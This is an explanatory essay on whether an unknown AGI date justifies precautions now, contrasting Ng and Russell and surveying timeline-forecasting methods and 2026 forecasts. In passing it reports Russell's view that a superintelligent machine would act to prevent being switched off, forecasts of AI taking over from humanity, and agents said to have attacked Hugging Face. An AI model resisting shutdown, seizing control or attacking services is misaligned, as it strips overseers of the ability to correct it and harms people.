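# Whether an unknown date for AGI is a reason to act now

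## The decision and the two arguments

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Nobody can say with confidence when they will succeed, partly because there is little data on how intelligence works. Researchers, funders, companies and governments still have to decide how much work to put into precautions now, such as research on keeping AGI under human control or rules for the firms that develop it. Some people think the unknown date is a reason to start at once, while others don't think it is a reason to start early.

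Two computer scientists put these positions into comparisons that people still repeat. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and by early 2015 he was working for the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview from that time, which appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil, for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution on Mars in hundreds of years, and the problem would be urgent then, but working on it today would not be productive. He said he did not know when evil AI might arrive, perhaps in hundreds of years or perhaps in thousands, but it was "so far away that I don’t know how to productively work on that."

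Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, replied in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on when it will occur and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because "we can’t say in advance how much time is needed." He also rejected the Mars comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while a great deal of money and talent already goes into making AI more capable. He thought a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

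Russell's own comparison is also limited, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path and year of impact, and nobody knows either for AGI. The comparison shows that a distant danger can justify early work if the work will take a long time, but it does not show what to do when the date is unknown.

### The terms

Forecasters define AGI differently, and its boundary is vague. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from below and rope themselves together before they reach it, but once inside they may not agree on when they entered. For planning, he prefers a threshold based on effects, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable,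 or that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because events after it are likely to disrupt any plan that has not yet produced its benefits.

A timeline is a person's probabilities for the dates at which AI might reach a stated milestone. The median date is the date by which that person thinks arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the date by which they see a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they see a 90% chance. Lead time is how long a precaution takes to work once started. Ord puts the lead time of a book at about five years, since the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and wait for it to come out and have an effect.

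People often quote the median alone, which is too little to decide on because it can make long preparations look futile and short ones look safe to delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose that in 2026 a government hears only "2030". It drops a five-year training programme that would finish in 2031, and it puts off until 2029 an emergency plan that takes a year to write. Ord's essay for Forethought divides Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term: 28% for the present term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On those figures, there was at least a 37% chance that the training programme would have been ready in time, and a 28% chance that AGI would arrive before anyone had started on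 the emergency plan.

### The argument for waiting

Ng's remark in 2015 was brief, and a later version of it contains a further reason. Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, quote him as saying of overpopulation on Mars that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out." With that addition, and in as strong a form as his statements allow, the argument is this:

1. Nobody knows a route from present methods to AGI, so its date is unknown and may be very distant.
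2. Until somebody knows the route, nobody knows what sort of system the precautions are for, and work done now will do little to reduce the harm.
3. As AGI comes nearer its design will become clearer, and enough time will remain to prepare.
4. The people and money that early work would take have better uses today.

Therefore, work aimed specifically at AGI should wait until there is something definite to work on.

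In the Splinter interview, Ng supported some of this by arguing that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He gave the example of machine translation, where the systems of the day had been trained on nearly all the world's parallel English and Chinese text and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. As for better uses, he was more concerned about machines displacing workers.

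In the stronger version, the unknown date matters because a researcher who cannot foresee the technology has little to work with. None of this means that the future is safe because it is uncertain. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* calls that inference a bad argument even if AI turns out well.

The argument depends heavily on there being enough time later. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the interview ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), one participant observed that Ng had not asked whether the problem might be worth working on unproductively. If preparation can wait without loss, low productivity is a good reason to delay it. Otherwise, slow and wasteful early work may be the only work anybody finishes before AGI arrives.

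### The argument for starting now

Russell's case does not require an early date. In an interview for the Carnegie Council (2020) he said he had no doubt that the technology of the time would not improve past human intelligence unless researchers solved some major open problems, among them how knowledge combines with learning and how to make decisions over long timescales. On the need for new ideas he and Ng were close. His argument, again at its strongest, is this:

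1. AGI is possible, people are spending heavily to build it, and nobody can rule out that it will arrive before precautions are ready.
2. If it did, the loss would be very large and perhaps beyond repair.
3. Nobody knows how long the precautions will take, and nobody can count on that much notice.
4. Some work begun now would make the precautions ready sooner, or make them better.

Therefore, some of that work should start now.

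The conclusion does not specify how much work to do or imply that AGI is near. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also separates the need to act from the date in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, using the physicist Leo Szilard as an example. Szilard's 1939 warning to the American government about nuclear weapons was useful even though he could not have told it that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. A participant in the *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* discussion similarly wrote that, in the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of AI, uncertainty means that "we should not be confident we have all the time we need."

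The premise that early work helps is easy to leave out. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) gives a deliberately minimal version of the argument. He says that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that a credible risk of that kind warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. The first commenter, fergusq, thought the probability far too high, but added an objection that would hold even if it were right: "Because the AGI technology does not exist, we cannot research it." Chappell defended his probability and said he did not know enough about safety research to comment on the objection.

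That exchange exposes a gap, because even a large and likely danger is no reason to spend money on measures that would not reduce it. Russell tries to fill the gap. He blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, and he wants researchers to replace it. They can start that work without an AGI to examine. It is harder to know whether their results would apply to whatever AGI turns out to be, and Ng's objection is strongest there.

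### Four quantities inside one question

"How much should we worry now?" runs together four quantities that a person can estimate separately:

- the chance that AGI arrives by each date
- the lead time of the precautions
- the loss if AGI arrives and the precautions are not ready
- how much of that loss early work would prevent, compared with the same work done later

The chance of being caught unprepared depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive and how long precautions take. Ord, for instance, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so by his estimate a precaution that takes five years has about a one in five chance of coming too late. How much that matters depends on the size of the loss and whether starting today would have prevented any of it. The case for early work fails if the chance, the loss or the usefulness of the work is close to zero, but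 it can survive a low value for one of them if the others are high.

Ng and Russell disagree about more than the date. Russell chose an asteroid fifty years away precisely because his argument holds even if AGI is distant. Ng spoke of centuries, and he remains doubtful. In July 2025, according to The Hans India's *Andrew Ng*, he called AGI overhyped and said that "for a long time" people would be able to do many things that AI cannot. But centuries are now an unusual estimate even among sceptics. Ord reports in the Forethought essay that many firm proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. If AGI is that close, Ng's argument depends on its other premises.

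One of those is about lead time. Ng expected plenty of time, and Russell said nobody could know how much was needed. Neither gave an estimate in years. Russell later told TIME that what matters is whether general-purpose AI or the knowledge of how to make it safe comes first. By 2023 he thought the AI was much more likely to come first.

At first, they did not disagree about the loss. In Ng's example of an overpopulated Mars, people die, and he granted that the problem would then be urgent. But at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, he dismissed the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, saying that "technology just doesn't work that way," as NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports.

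They disagree most about how useful early work is, and here too Ng's position has changed. When asked in New Delhi about OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, he said these were "engineering problems to be solved." Engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly, he argued, but they have made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and AI is now going through the same process. He therefore no longer holds that there is nothing to work on, and he expects safety to come from repairing existing systems. Aviation could learn that way because the industry survived each crash. Russell does not expect the same chance with a superintelligent machine, which he thinks would foresee any attempt to switch it off and act to prevent it. The value of early work therefore depends partly on how hard it would be to recover from a first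 failure, since a failure that is harder to recover from leaves less room for later repairs.

### Worry, action and who decides

Worry is also a feeling, and a poor guide to what someone thinks should happen. Russell founded a research centre on the problem, yet he told an interviewer around 2021 that his worry was not a "visceral fear", according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, took a middle position, as paraphrased by a participant in the discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*: people should talk about the problem but not yet act, because there is some risk but less than the public believes. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng told a San Francisco audience in March 2016 that he did not object to people starting committees on the subject, but added, "I don’t want to be on it."

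The remark about committees has a serious point. Ng was deciding for himself, and a researcher with other valuable work can reasonably leave AGI to colleagues without believing that everyone should. That researcher also has only one career to commit, and a doctorate or a new field of study is worthwhile only if AGI is some years away.

A funder can support work suited to several timelines at once. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, for example, detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon. Supporting politicians in junior offices, who may rise to influential ones, and building up a community of safety researchers in China are more valuable if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045.

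Companies that develop AI are in a different position because their spending helps determine when AGI arrives, so they can change the chance of early arrival as well as the state of the precautions. According to NDTV Profit, Ng told an audience in New Delhi that alarm brings these companies publicity and investors and helps them press for rules against freely available competitors. If he is right, a company's alarm is weaker evidence of danger, but these motives don't affect whether its precautions would work.

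A government is responsible for people who have no say in the matter, and it cannot leave the problem to anyone else. Some of its measures, such as treaties and new institutions, are also among the slowest to put in place. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, though he cannot rule out arrival within nine months. According to Wiblin's summary of their 2026 interview, Ord advises governments to hedge against early arrival while starting on the institutions and treaties that may need many years.

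## Getting from little knowledge of intelligence to a range of dates

A government can hedge only if it has some idea how likely the early and late dates are. No theory of intelligence establishes what a machine needs to match people, so forecasters start from a few indirect facts and add assumptions. Careful people working from much the same facts have reached median dates many decades apart.

### What there is to go on

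Biologists know of only one species with general intelligence. Its existence proves that a physical system the size of a human head can be generally intelligent, but one example isn't enough to tell how many other designs would work or how hard they are to find.

How long different abilities took to evolve gives some evidence of how hard they are to reproduce in machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is far easier to make a computer play checkers like an expert than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He suggested that evolution had worked on perception and movement for much longer than on abstract reasoning, and that older skills take more computation to reproduce (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). If he was right, a machine that solves doctoral-level mathematics may still lack the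 skills that are hardest to reproduce. This matters less if AGI means matching people at mental work, since much of what Moravec thought hard is physical.

Forecasters also use the brain as a reference point. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the American funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to match the brain on cognitive tasks. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives his median as 10¹⁵ operations per second (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). Thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so by this estimate a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while they grow up and learn a trade. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a third as many, but the model was far less than a third of the way to matching a competent adult. Even with a good estimate of how much computing a brain does,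 forecasters still don't know what a machine would have to compute.

Scaling laws are the most precise regularity researchers have found in artificial systems. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers train models of several sizes and fit a curve to the results. The loss falls smoothly as models get more computation, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a developer can predict the loss of a much larger model before building it. But the curve doesn't show how low the loss must be before a model can find errors in a contract or plan an experiment. Developers mostly learn that by testing the finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the looser claim that, over the last few years, models trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

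### The selection effect in the evidence from evolution

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers drew a bolder conclusion from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, they argued, and engineers, who can plan, already do better than evolution in some areas, so engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

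Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this argument. It assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not establish that. Human-level intelligence might appear on most planets with life, or it might take such extraordinary luck that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever has it. In both cases, all observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because the planets where it failed to evolve have no observers. This is called an observation selection effect. If luck on that scale was needed, engineers may be looking for something far rarer than the argument suggests.

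How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as though she were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so she gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence for whichever outcome has more people. Tails has a hundred times as many, which exactly cancels the evidence from her room number, so she gives heads a probability of 1/2.

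Anyone who accepts self-indication must conclude almost automatically that intelligence evolves easily, because the universe would then contain far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion about biology with hardly any biological evidence. If someone uses self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence either way, and the case for easy evolution needs facts that the selection effect does not guarantee.

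The intelligence of other animals is one such fact. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily on other evolutionary branches. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on branches separate from ours. Evolving fairly complex brains from simple nervous systems therefore probably didn't require exceptional luck. Luck could still have mattered at other steps, since nervous systems evolved only once and no other living species has reached human ability. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that cannot be extended, much as a chess program can beat every human at chess but do nothing else.

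The timing of evolution is another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explained with an analogy to picking locks. Imagine that people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and that we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful runs, each hard lock takes about the same time, even if one of them would normally take a million years, and about as much time is left over at the end. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has roughly another billion habitable years, so there is room for only a handful of such improbable steps. Hanson calculated that if there had been seven, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have produced it as early as Earth did. The same model allows at most one such step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

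The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar dates. Intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to appear. If it typically arose quickly, we should expect to have arisen earlier, and it would be a coincidence if its typical time matched the lifespan of a planet. Carter therefore thought it likely that the typical time is far longer and that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence. His argument is compatible with the evidence from octopuses, since the improbable steps could have come before nervous systems. Engineers could then skip those steps, because they can build a computer without recreating the living cell.

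Even if evolution needed no special luck to produce intelligence, copying it by brute force would take a huge amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they thought that even a century of continued improvement in chips would not be enough. A smarter search could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they had no good way to tell which. The evolutionary evidence makes it more credible that engineers can build AGI, but the uncertainty is too large to estimate when.

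### A forecast from past failure

A forecaster can also ignore how intelligence works and look only at how long people have tried to build it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how confident that person should be about tomorrow. Applied to AGI, his rule of succession works like this:

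1. Count each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, as one trial. By 2026 there have been 70 trials and 70 failures.
2. Assume that every year has the same chance of success, and that before the work began every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.
3. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). For the next year this gives 1/72.
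4. Every further failure lowers the chance a little. The probability that all of the next ten years fail is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 71/81.

The probability of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. For any number of years *m*, the probability is *m*/(71 + *m*). The median is 2097, 71 years from now, and the 80% interval runs from about 2034 to about 2665. Somebody who knew only the record of failure would still see a one in ten chance of AGI within eight years.

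Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, identified two serious faults in the rule. First, it gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. That is implausibly high for an ambitious research programme. Second, its results depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. Changing the trials from one year to two lowers the figure for the first decade to 83%, and changing them to one month raises it to 99%. Because the answer depends on this choice, there is no neutral way to turn total ignorance into a probability.

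To fix this, he kept the updating from failures but started from a lower chance of success in the first year. He chose that chance by looking at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven past examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete. From these and other comparisons, all of which he considered fairly weak, he settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value.

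With that starting point, 70 failures lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/370, and the probability of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. The harder people expected the problem to be, the less seventy years without a solution should change their minds. So past failure alone can't justify near-certainty that AGI is far off. Davidson reckoned that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% would be relying mainly on a belief, held from the start, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

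### Counting computing power instead of years

A year is a poor trial of whether AGI is possible if nobody can afford a useful computer that year, so Davidson also counted trials by research inputs. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. In another, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system.

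A rougher version with his figures shows why this matters. Let a trial be a tenfold increase in that computing. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computation fell by eleven factors of ten. Davidson started his count at one dollar's worth, and GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, which adds nearly seven more. That makes about 18 failed trials. For the period from 2020 to 2036 he expected prices to fall another hundredfold, and he considered two levels of spending on the largest system:

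- At $100 million, the period contains about three more trials, and Laplace's rule gives 3/22, or 14%.
- At $100 billion, it contains about six, and the rule gives 6/25, or 24%.

If the rule counts calendar years, it gives 20% in both cases, because sixteen years pass regardless of spending. If it counts computing, a boom in investment brings AGI closer and a slump pushes it back. Investment has since boomed. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3. The increase from GPT-4 alone would be four tenfold increases.

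Davidson's full calculation used his lower starting chances. In 2021 it gave these probabilities of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest computing used | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The computing row is higher partly because Davidson expected computing to grow fast, and partly because he gave half the weight to starting the count late. If AGI needs a machine at least as powerful as a brain, the failures of the 1960s are hardly evidence, since no program could have succeeded on the computers of the day. After combining the three approaches and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he put the chance at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036.

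Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, but the simple model implies the reverse. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these versions, the annual probability starts very low, rises, and then slowly declines. After a few decades, it was within a factor of two of the simple model's probability, because nobody knows how many of the achievements remain.

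A more serious weakness is that the method leaves out all evidence about what AI can already do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission may now make them too low. His figures are best read as a prior, to be updated with evidence about current systems.

### Biological anchors

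Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate what AGI would cost. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when somebody could afford the computation to train a transformative model. Her method treats computing as a key bottleneck in AI progress, as Epoch AI explains. This replaces a vague question about intelligence with a measurable one about the number of operations needed and their price.

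Her main calculation has four inputs:

- **Running cost.** She took the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶, to allow for the state of neural network design in 2020.
- **Size.** Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations for each parameter. At the same ratio, the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
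- **Data.** A scaling law gives the number of examples that a network of that size needs to learn from.
- **Horizon length.** This is how long the model has to work, in its own time, before it can tell how well it did. Predicting a word takes about a second, handling a customer's phone call takes minutes, and some important human abilities may show their worth only after years.

Multiplying the computation needed to run the model for one second by the horizon length in seconds and the number of examples gives the computation needed to train it. Cotra's median ranged from about 10³¹ operations for short horizons to about 10³⁸ for long ones. The lower figure is about 30 million times what GPT-3's training used. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Since a year has about 30 million seconds, horizon length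 accounts for almost all of the gap between the two medians.

She also considered other anchors but gave each less weight. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, it might need only the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs during a human upbringing. If developers had to repeat the work of evolution, she estimated they would need about 10⁴¹ operations. These two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so biology alone leaves the estimate very uncertain.

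The remaining step is to turn computation into dates. Each year better algorithms reduce the computation required, chips get cheaper and companies spend more, so at some point the largest affordable training run becomes big enough. Cotra was right about much of this mechanism but put the date too late. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander credited her in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* with predicting the AI boom and seeing that larger models would keep improving, but wrote that the original date "no longer seems plausible".

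Small errors in such a model grow quickly. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required for training every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of 16 over a decade, while halving it every year reduces it by a factor of about 1,000. She could not have used facts about the brain to predict the rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, according to Alexander's summary in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*. He thought progress was more likely to come from unpredictable changes of method, such as AI's earlier move away from hand-written logical rules, than from steady improvement in algorithms. A new method could also make AGI possible with far less computing power than extrapolations from current methods suggest, so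 he expected it sooner than Cotra did. Alexander observed that the first two objections mostly make the forecast less certain, and that only the third is a reason to move it earlier. Later forecasts did move earlier, but much of the progress came from the scaling that Cotra had built her model on, so it supports Yudkowsky's conclusion more than his reasons.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set limits. The evolutionary anchor seems like a natural upper limit, because a process that has worked once should work again with the same resources. The selection effect weakens this argument. If Earth was one lucky planet among a vast number, repeating its history once would probably not produce intelligence, and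 10⁴¹ operations would not be an upper limit.

### The view that key ideas are missing

All these calculations assume that AGI becomes more likely as its inputs grow. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has done research on aligning AI with human intentions, doubts that the most important input is growing much. He thinks AGI will probably come from combining a number of ideas about intelligence as deep as probability theory or the training method behind today's networks. Such ideas come from a few original thinkers. Companies have multiplied their spending on computing, but the number of these thinkers hasn't grown nearly as much. Extra staff can barely speed up the work either, because many of the ideas depend on earlier ones.

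This view also weakens the appeal to evolution. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a large enough simulated evolution would eventually produce intelligence, but he expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing, because designing an environment in which intelligence keeps developing is an unsolved problem. He also does not accept the argument that AGI must be close because nobody can see an obstacle. A bridge stays up because engineers have worked out how to make it bear weight, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for AGI.

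A person who speaks fluently about a branch of mathematics can usually recognise its ideas in a new setting and adapt them. Benson-Tilsen argues that people wrongly infer the same ability from a large language model's fluent text. He says the model has drawn its concepts from enormous amounts of data and can't rework them as a human would. Yann LeCun also rejects large language models as a route to human-level intelligence.

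In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within roughly 10 to 15 years, with a median arrival date of about 2075. He stressed that these were guesses. He was also unsure of his main claim, and allowed that people might already have all the ideas they need, or might find the missing ones within only a couple of decades.

The strongest reply is that AI has kept gaining abilities that nobody had a theory for. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that in 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent paragraph. By 2025 language models were writing fluent essays, doing well in competition mathematics and beating human experts on some graduate-level science questions, and they have improved since. Researchers trained larger models on more data, improved the training, and found out afterwards what the models could do, without first discovering how reasoning works and programming it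 in. Kokotajlo has made the related point that farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders started with animals that evolution had already refined, while AI developers have no such stock to select from. The distinction is fair, but developers do start with something comparable, the huge written record of human thought. The growth in AI abilities over the last few years shows that much mental work can be done without a theory of intelligence. It can't show that all of it can, because an ability that depends on a missing idea would stay absent however quickly the others improved. But each new ability leaves fewer that could depend on a missing idea.

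The view also supports late dates less than it seems to, because nobody can know how many new ideas are still needed or when people will have them. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen both believe that progress depends on unpredictable insights, but Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would come earlier than the calculations suggested, while Benson-Tilsen thought it would probably come later.

### What ignorance does to the range

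Someone who doesn't know which of these approaches is right has no reason to adopt whichever gives the latest date. Davidson could not tell whether to count years, researchers or computing, so he gave each a third of the weight and reached a figure between the extremes. Weighting also works for larger disagreements. Suppose that under a sceptic's favourite model, AGI has a 2% chance of arriving within ten years. She admits a 30% chance that the model is wrong, in which case she thinks the probability would be 40%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%, and 12 percentage points of that come from the possibility that her model is wrong.

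Doubt has the opposite effect on an enthusiast. If his model gives 90% and he has the same doubts about it, his overall probability falls to 75%. Both forecasts become less confident and spread over more years. The sceptic now gives more weight to years he had almost ruled out, and the enthusiast gives more to years after he expected AGI to arrive.

A wide range of dates can include a real chance that AGI arrives soon, even if the range looks as if it favours distant dates. Its late side can stretch much further than its early side because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take centuries. The range calculated from Laplace's rule reached 2665, yet a tenth of its probability fell before about 2034. When Ng said "hundreds or perhaps thousands of years", he was very unsure which century AGI would arrive in but very confident that it would not be this one, and that confidence needs its own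 evidence.

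## What forecasters say now, and how earlier forecasts did

As of late November 2026, forecasters who have weighed this kind of evidence give dates from 2027 to 2050. The dates differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Some dates also hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and one is based on answers that are two years old.

### The current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. One milestone it forecasts is automated coding, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for this of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland). A harder milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached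 roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, is about as worried. In a lecture published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was a high risk of AI taking over from humanity within three years. He would not give an exact probability, because there is no quantitative model or reference class to base one on, and any number would be "an expression of someone's subjective opinion." He did give a number for superintelligence on Dwarkesh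 Patel's podcast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" that it arrives within a year if development does not slow.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That is two years later than Toby Ord's median for transformative AI. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

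*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had predicted AGI within five years. His co-founder Shane Legg said in December 2025 that he had put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% since 2009. His forecast is for what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

The remaining forecasts combine many people's answers. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and on the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts alongside superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. It published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences,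 and asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | April 2026 | Automated coding | Medians mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
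| The same | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
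| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034; 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

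### What definitions explain

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. In their 2023 survey for AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be better and cheaper at every task, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The respondents were evidently reacting to the wording, which is a reason not to put much trust in either date.

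The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because one question requires more than the other. The easier question requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. The harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so a forecaster who expects robots to lag behind software should give it a later date.

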